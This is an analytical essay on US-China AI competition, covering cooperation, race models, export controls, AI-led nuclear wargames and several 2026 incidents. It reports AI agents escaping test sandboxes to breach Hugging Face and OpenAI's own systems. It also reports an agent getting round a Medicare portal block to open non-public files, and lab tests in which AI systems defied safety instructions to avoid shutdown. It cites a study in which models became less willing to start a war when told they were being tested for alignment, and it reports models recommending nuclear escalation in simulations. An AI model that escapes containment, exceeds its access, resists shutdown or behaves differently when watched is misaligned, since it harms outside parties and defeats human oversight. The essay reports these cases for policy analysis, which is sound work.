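# Can cooperation keep AI competition between major powers stable?

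## What is being claimed, and what would stability mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of the main areas of competition between the United States and China. Companies in the two countries develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), a summary of a scientific assessment published in July 2026. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose models at any given time "frontier models". Governments want these models for economic growth, intelligence work and their armed forces. They also worry about the risks, because a model that finds flaws in software or helps with dangerous biology can do harm far from the country that built it.

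One answer to that worry is that the rivals should keep competing but agree on some limits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a modest version of this answer in a speech in New York on 10 November 2026, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected Washington and Beijing to compare how they test advanced models before release and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries differ. The larger claim is that agreement on rules, compatible standards and joint institutions can keep the competition from ending in war, a large accident or loss of control over AI systems.

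### The argument in premises

Laid out so that a reader can attack it piece by piece, the argument runs like this:

1. Competition in AI adds to risks that cross borders, and no power can contain those risks alone.
2. Division between the competitors slows the work of understanding and reducing the risks.
3. Rivals can agree on some limits, notice when someone breaks them, and keep them while competing on everything else.
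4. Therefore shared rules, compatible standards and joint institutions can hold the rivalry within safe limits.

Before the May summit in Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, argued that someone can misuse an AI model to cause catastrophe anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. This is convincing evidence that the risk crosses borders, but less convincing evidence that competition causes it, because people could also misuse a model in a world with only one AI power. To blame competition, one has to show that rivals take risks they would otherwise avoid, and the evidence for that is weaker. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the cautious judgement of 40 well-placed experts, without measurements to support it, that coordinated action on shared standards "could mitigate risks"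 by avoiding a race to the bottom between companies and countries.

The panel found contradictory national rules, no comparable standards for evaluating models and little coordination between jurisdictions. These are signs of fragmentation, the splitting of AI supply chains, research, rules and institutions into blocs that do not share or recognise each other's work. They do not yet show that fragmentation slows safety research.

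Informed people disagree most about whether rivals can keep limits at all. Chatham House, the British international affairs institute, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for now. It argues that Washington has no incentive to sign a treaty binding an industry it can regulate at home, and that Beijing cannot accept inspections that expose confidential model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model) to outsiders. The sceptics have some support from President Donald Trump, who was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, is more hopeful. It describes a technology world splintering into blocs, but with major powers beginning to agree about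 the most catastrophic dangers. The two assessments are largely compatible, because a government can agree about which risks matter and still refuse any enforceable limit.

### Two meanings of alignment

The word "alignment" has two meanings in this subject. Policy alignment is agreement between states on what AI should not do and which risks matter. Technical alignment is the engineering problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The United Nations panel lists deception and loss of control among the prominent technical failures, and cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

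Success at one does not bring the other. If engineers solved technical alignment completely, a general could have a system that does exactly what he orders, including attacking a neighbouring country. And if two governments agreed in every detail that AI must stay under human control, the agreement would not make AI systems obey. The panel judges that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, so the governments would be promising something their engineers cannot yet deliver.

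### Three ways to cooperate

Policy alignment can exist without agreement on definitions or verification. Trump and his Chinese counterpart, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and the two accounts match only loosely. Bessent spoke of military decisions and ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", while Xinhua quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control in general. Neither account defines what counts as taking part or as a major action, and neither names anyone who would check compliance.

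Interoperability means that countries can use their rules, tests or standards together, or recognise each other's, without making them identical. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge gives the example of the European Union and Singapore. Their transparency mechanisms look incompatible, but both let people affected by an AI decision examine it, contest it and get it corrected. Regulators who judge by that outcome could accept each other's systems without setting up a joint body. This is an easy case because the EU and Singapore share an aim. An American and a Chinese laboratory would have interoperability without policy alignment if they ran the same test of whether a model can break into a power grid, and reported the result on the same scale, while their governments disagreed about whether anyone should be allowed to sell a model that succeeds.

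Institutional cooperation consists of the bodies and routines through which states regularly meet, share information or make decisions. It can also exist without other kinds of cooperation. In July 2026 the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes that same summer.

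More institutions can even intensify a rivalry. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that a "regime complex" would govern AI, rather than a single organisation. A regime is the set of treaties, norms, bodies and routines by which states govern one issue, and a regime complex is a collection of overlapping bodies with different members and no authority over one another. This flexibility lets China talk to the United States in one body when it isn't a member of another. It also lets a dissatisfied power move to a friendlier forum or set up a competing one. The number of meetings and organisations is therefore poor evidence that cooperation is working.

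### Three parts of stability

"Global stability" is too vague to test, so it helps to ask about war, precautions and accidents separately.

In a stable competition, AI would neither cause a war nor widen one. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that it must. AI could weaken crisis stability by cutting the time leaders have to decide, or by leading one government to believe that its rival is about to gain an irreversible lead. Wars between major powers are rare, so a few years without one are little evidence of stability. Better evidence would be how many minutes a commander has to overrule a machine's recommendation, and whether officials on the other side answer the hotline during a real scare.

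Competition should also not become a race, meaning a contest in which each side cuts precautions to avoid finishing second. Competition can be fast without becoming a race in this sense. The relevant measures are how many weeks developers test a model before release, which models they hold back, and which safety commitments they abandon, citing a competitor. Outsiders can currently measure little of this. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, as the United Nations panel notes, but each developer defines its own thresholds, and there is no standard evaluation or external check of them.

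Finally, no accident should spread from one country to many. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads through connected systems, and shared software makes this easier. The panel describes how, within a few weeks of testing in 2026, advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, which programs worldwide use to process video. An attacker, or a badly supervised AI agent, that exploited such a flaw before anyone repaired it could hit users in dozens of countries on the same day. Two useful measures are the number of countries an incident reaches and the number of hours before the first government warns the others.

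Improving one part of stability can weaken another. Safety research that a government shares with its rival may prevent an accident but also help the rival catch up, which makes the race closer. Export controls on chips may slow a competitor while increasing its fear of permanent inferiority, and that fear weakens crisis stability. Anyone who calls a policy stabilising ought to say which part of stability it improves.

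### Why defensive steps alarm a rival

A government might buy AI to find the weak points in its own networks. Its neighbour learns of the purchase but cannot tell whether the tool will search the neighbour's networks next, so it buys one too, along with something to hit back with. The first government now faces a new threat, and both can end up in more danger even if neither wants a fight. This is a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe and provokes a response.

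Much of AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, which makes the dilemma worse. The skill that lets a defender find and patch an old software flaw also lets an attacker find and exploit it. Inspectors who count missiles know roughly what the missiles are for, but they can't tell from the number of chips in a data centre whether the chips are being used to design medicines, answer customers or plan an attack.

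Whether cooperation can keep the contest between the United States and China stable depends largely on whether that contest is a security dilemma, in which both governments mainly want to be safe. If it is, hotlines, advance notice and other confidence-building measures (steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons or capabilities) address the cause of the tension. If one government mainly wants dominance, it will treat the other's restraint as an opening. Governments cannot be confident about each other's motives, which also change with leaders. The argument therefore relies heavily on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Good verification would let a government cooperate with a rival whose intentions it distrusts.

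### Who competes, and with what

Building a frontier model takes engineers, data and compute (the chips and processing power used to train and run AI systems). Compute is the easiest to count because it consists of physical machines. The United Nations panel estimated in July 2026 that the United States held about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China about 15%, and the rest of the world 10%.

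These shares are approximate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same split for March 2025, but its data set has low coverage. In that data, China's share appears to reach about 40% in early 2022 before falling, though its authors were unsure whether the peak was real. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. A machine's location also doesn't determine who uses it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese users rent abroad through the cloud, and puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The methods differ considerably, but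 the American lead is large in every estimate that measures it.

The United States leads China by less than two to one in notable AI models, compared with five to one in computing power. The United Nations panel counted 59 such models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everyone else. Private firms produced 91% of them, so a government that signs an agreement about frontier AI is largely making a promise about how its companies will behave.

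Everyone else has influence at particular points. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The European Union can set binding conditions for companies that want to sell to its citizens. This influence is real but slow to take effect. Refusing to sell new machines does not affect the chips already running in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, and no European government can decide when an American or Chinese company trains its next model.

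Russia is not among the leaders in large AI machines or notable models, but its nuclear arsenal and UN Security Council veto allow it to endanger crisis stability or block a binding Council decision without training a frontier model. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states can offer sites, energy, money and votes. Epoch AI lists a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the local company G42 would build and operate with American partners. Hosting such a campus gives a country bargaining power over where computing happens, but much less over what the models do. The United Nations panel judges that most governments, including some rich ones, lack the expertise even to assess a frontier model.

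Two governments that host 90% of the largest machines could cover most of the frontier with a bilateral agreement. But the leading government has less to gain from a limit, and the other has reason to suspect that a limit would keep it in second place.

### What would count as evidence

The claim is that cooperation causes stability, so the absence of disaster alone cannot confirm it. Deterrence, luck or a secure American lead might produce the same result.

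The claim would be supported by past cases in which rivals accepted a limit that required them to give up something they valued, kept to it while they remained hostile, and behaved differently because of it. In AI, supporting evidence would include a shared test that led a developer to delay a model, a warning from one government that let another fix a security flaw in time, or testing periods that stayed the same length as competition intensified. Evidence against the claim would include states signing only what they had already planned to do, cheating without being detected, or creating more joint bodies while taking fewer precautions. The claim would also be weaker if shared safety work mostly helped the weaker side catch up, or if one side could get the same safety by acting alone.

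The Shenzhen meeting so far fits both the optimistic and the sceptical view. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, days after Washington had moved to further restrict China's access to the underlying technology. An optimist can say that the two leaders kept a dangerous subject separate from their dispute over chips, while a sceptic can reply that the promises required no sacrifice. The sceptic's view will weaken if a military gives up a system it wanted, or if a government reports an embarrassing incident before it has to.

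## How does competition make advanced AI more dangerous?

Competition can do harm in two ways. It can turn into a race, which makes an accident more likely even if nobody wants a fight. AI may also make a military crisis harder to control, even if every system works exactly as intended.

The risk of losing control of AI and the risk of war do not always rise together. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated both risks in several possible futures. For a world like today's, in which governments regulate AI companies lightly, they rated the risk of losing control high and the risk of war medium. They reversed those ratings for a world in which states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They rated both risks high for a world in which the US government runs a project to build advanced AI first. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers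 who favour an international halt, and are not based on measurements.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the danger of racing, which later researchers have extended. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

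A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At μ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

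Take the case in which no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice, and in equilibrium they settle on the same s, from which none of them gains by moving alone. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is s·e. The expected gain is ε·s·e/μ.
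- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s·e/μ = 1/n. Safety cannot exceed 1, which gives:

s = min(1, μ/(n·e)), with a probability of disaster of 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result and write it as two cases, μ/(en) when μ is smaller than en, and 1 otherwise.

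With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Reducing safety improves a team's chances of winning by the same amount in both races, but a team with four rivals would probably have lost anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose complete safety and the risk disappears, but a small increase in e to 0.6 raises the risk to 17%.

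Nobody has measured e or μ for the United States and China, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing why rivals might want an agreement and why they might break it. In the two-team race with e = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 in equilibrium, but 0.5 if both keep a promise of complete safety. A team that secretly cut its safety to 0.8 would raise its own expected payoff by only 0.04, to 0.54, and lower its honest rival's by 0.18, to 0.32. An agreement could therefore make both sides better off, but only if they can verify compliance.

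### Why knowing more can be worse

Most proposals for cooperation assume that rivals are safer when they know more about each other. In this model they often are not. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Minding a loss (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
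| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is strong has room to take precautions, but one that knows it is weak gambles because it will almost certainly lose otherwise. Teams that don't know their own strength can't react to it in either way, and in the third row only that ignorance keeps the risk at zero.

When everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the leader and the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without inviting a challenge. If e = 1, the risk is 50% when the gap is 0.5 and 90% when it is 0.1.

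In this model, the higher score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The first state wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)), where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues found.

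When luck matters enough that a small lead decides little, public knowledge of how close two states are is safer than private knowledge. States that discover they are close have less reason to panic, and states that discover they are far apart still compete less. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, openness is more dangerous only when m, which sets how decisive a lead is, exceeds about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%. They also found that risk rises when the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, because each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. That version is closer to AI, where the runner-up also builds and releases powerful systems.

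It is unclear whether AI is a decisive race in this sense, but governments' beliefs about it may matter more than the truth, as the atomic bomb showed. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the British and American governments believed they could forecast the remaining work. Secrecy and spending rose, and the United States went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Germany was much less of a threat than the Allies had feared, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

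A wide gap between rivals can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back from a risky technology until it catches up. But when enmity is high, a larger gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result.

If these models are right, Washington and Beijing have reason to be careful about what they share. They could share a method for testing whether an AI system is dangerous without revealing much about who is ahead. Publishing a joint table of scores would show exactly who is ahead, which could make the race worse if the scores are close and both governments believe that a small lead will be decisive.

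### What developers have done under pressure

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the formula s = Δ/e, because the company's caution now depends partly on the size of its lead. The change is good evidence that competition has affected a developer's written rules, but it does not show that Anthropic tested its models for less time afterwards.

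Six months later, some training stopped anyway after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in July. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

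The race model does not allow for these pauses. Its teams choose their level of safety once, learn nothing along the way and suffer only if the final product fails. A real company whose software breaks into someone else's computers has to deal with customers, lawyers and politicians straight away, whatever its rivals are doing. The pauses therefore count against the bleakest reading of the model, in which competition always overrides caution. But they were partial, the August ones lasted only weeks, and all of them followed incidents, so they don't show how far competition had already weakened precautions.

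The policy and the pauses are weak evidence about races between states. OpenAI and Anthropic answer to the same government, which could order both to stop on the same day, but nobody can give that order to the United States and China. A military programme also has no customers to lose and can often hide its accidents. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps omitted, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note. I expect a government would be slower than a company to pause after the same accident, and outsiders might never learn of the accident.

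### How AI could turn a crisis into a war

Competition can cause accidents without any fighting, but it also creates a separate military danger by shortening the time leaders have to decide. If AI finds targets and plans attacks in minutes, a leader who waits an hour for better information may fear losing the means to respond. This can happen even when humans make the decisions, if each side believes the other can act faster than diplomats can talk. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in 2023 that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that deterrence depends on. Faster analysis could also help by exposing a false alarm sooner, but only if leaders use the time it saves to think.

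Governments may even have a reason to give up some control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because humans had less control over them. Automating retaliation to deter an attack also makes it harder to call off a response to a false alarm.

AI recommendations are another source of danger. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, but a language model could still summarise the intelligence and draft the options that those humans choose from. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent such advice would be by giving eight language models the same questions five times each. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation, and on 24% a model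 recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked once would see one answer with a tidy rationale, and no sign that the next might be different. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either, since Google's Gemini was the most consistent of the eight and also recommended nuclear use most often.

These figures describe the advice, but the harm depends on whether people follow it. A staff that treats the advice as one opinion among several is in much less danger than one that has cut its human analysts because the software is faster.

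Governments can also misjudge what a rival has. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the Americans would conclude they were far behind and give way. The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand.

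AI makes it easier to misjudge a rival's strength, because models are harder to assess from outside than missiles. A government that exaggerates its military AI to frighten a rival may instead prompt a buildup, as Khrushchev did when he exaggerated the Soviet missile force. If a government hides a real advance, a rival that doesn't know about it may start a conflict it would otherwise have avoided.

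### What the wargames found

Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

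At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out strategic attacks occurred three times, twice because the accident rule made GPT-5.2's action more severe than the one it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

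Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than the other models'. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time in open-ended games and every time in games with a deadline. The deadline was a final turn after which any loss was permanent, so the result illustrates the pressure on a side that believes it must act now or accept permanent defeat. It is weaker evidence about shortened decision time, because the model had as much room to reason on the final turn as on any other. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the story.

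The scoring also encouraged escalation. Territory moved towards the side that escalated more, in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Because the game rewarded escalation and the models could see the results of earlier turns, it is not very surprising that none of them made concessions.

Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear use far less often. Their benchmark, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, has 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts and about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the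 United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

The gap between 95% and 2% arises partly because Payne counted games rather than individual choices, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the scenarios and the way two aggressive players provoke each other. Even within one family of models, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of Payne's games, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The 95% and 2% figures depend largely on the models and test conditions, so neither describes how AI in general behaves in a nuclear crisis.

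Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change how models answer questions about war. Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) asked 20 newer models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war under 32 combinations of costs and chances of success. The average was about 21. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered it to about 7, and all 20 models became less willing. Without the sentence, 17 of them gave most weight to the chance of winning; with it, 12 gave most weight to civilian casualties. Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

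All this supports a serious objection to the wargames, that simulated play is weak evidence about real command. A language model risks nothing by launching a missile in a game. It has no family in the target city, no general who might refuse the order, and no night to think it over. It may also behave differently because something in the prompt resembles a test or a game. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of language models in simulated conflicts, explicitly does not claim that their behaviour mirrors that of human leaders or states. Payne acknowledges that his 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

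If the objection is right, these games can't predict what an American president or a Chinese general would do. It is a weaker answer to the worry about machine advice, because testing that worry means measuring the model's own tendencies, which are unstable. The most relevant comparison is an earlier wargame, from 2024, about a crisis between the United States and China. Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts facing the same situation. A better experiment would put officers on both sides, give only some of them machine advice, and count how often the advice changes an order.

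## Does a divided world make less progress on AI safety?

A government can test on its own whether advice from AI makes its officers more aggressive. Other lessons about AI safety come from accidents, and the most instructive accident may happen in a rival's laboratory. The case for cooperation depends on the assumption that rivals who share less will learn more slowly, and that this will put both in more danger.

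A divided world makes less progress on AI safety only if the risk crosses borders, the two countries have pulled apart, and the split keeps knowledge or tools from people who could use them. The loss must also outweigh whatever the world gains from having several systems and sets of rules. There is good evidence that the risk is shared and that the split is real. The evidence about lost knowledge consists mostly of single cases, and nobody has measured how fast safety research would go in a less divided world.

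### Two break-ins in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced, on systems meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

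Hugging Face detected the intruder but did not know who had sent it. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

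The other break-in happened earlier but took much longer to discover. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI noticed only in August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

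Australia first heard of the break-in on 10 September, when OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. That was 84 days after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI had found it. The agency told the country's cyber security centre five days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard the weekend before he announced the breach on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The damage was small. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor".

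These cases clearly show that countries share the risk, because a company's test or research task in one country can end up inside another government's computers without anyone planning an attack. They are weaker evidence of how much harm such an accident could do. They also don't show that rivalry keeps incidents secret, because Australia is an American ally and Hugging Face is an American company. Still, a rival can hardly expect to hear sooner than an ally that waited 84 days for an email to a public mailbox.

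### How far the two countries have pulled apart

The clearest evidence of division is US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that could help its military. A year later BIS extended the limits to less capable chips and to more of the countries through which chips might reach China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. BIS partly eased the controls in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

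On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent rather than buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips that a foreign data centre installed earlier, if it later starts renting them out in this way. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the department thinks chips are likely to be diverted from there to China.

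The Chinese foreign ministry said that the rule went against understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days after the announcement, Xi still called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks, Global Times (2026) reported from Shenzhen.

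It is hard to say whether the chip rules slow safety research. Many safety experiments need a few dozen chips or fewer, well below the new limit, so a Chinese laboratory could still rent enough for them, though tests on the largest models need more. The rules may do more harm politically, by making officials who feel cheated over chips less willing to share anything else, but this is a guess about their motives.

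On 12 June 2026 the United States also ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. The company could not immediately sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. On its face, the order shut out British safety testers as well as Chinese companies, although the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

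American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and had trained their own models on the answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the charge, and outsiders cannot check its logs. But developers who believe they are being copied have a reason to show less of their models' reasoning to outsiders, including safety researchers who want to study it.

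Data on joint research are less dramatic. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2023, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only about 2% in 2021. *Wired* found that about 3% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors at institutions in both countries in 2025, about the same share as in 2024. Joint research seems to have levelled off at a low share rather than collapsed. Neither count separates out safety research, which is a small part of the field. A handful of research groups could noticeably change the number of joint safety papers, so little can be inferred about that number from the general figures.

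### Five ways division could slow safety work

If a country keeps an AI incident secret, developers elsewhere cannot learn from it. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, New York has set a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting, according to GCSP. These reports go to domestic authorities. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, and Beijing kept the report secret, an American company could make the same mistake in a similar test a month later. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have discussed would address this problem. The Medicare case shows that warnings can arrive late even when the parties are on good terms. The claim that rivalry adds to the secrecy is an inference, because outsiders cannot count foreign incidents they never hear about.

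Researchers in separate blocs may also do the same work twice. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, have developed their own requirements for testing extreme risks before release. Some duplication is useful because a second team can catch the first team's errors. More is lost when researchers don't share their results. Chatham House points out that developers have commercial reasons to hide what their systems can do and security reasons to hide their weaknesses. Two companies in San Francisco have the same reasons to keep secrets from each other, so ending the rivalry between governments would remove only part of the secrecy.

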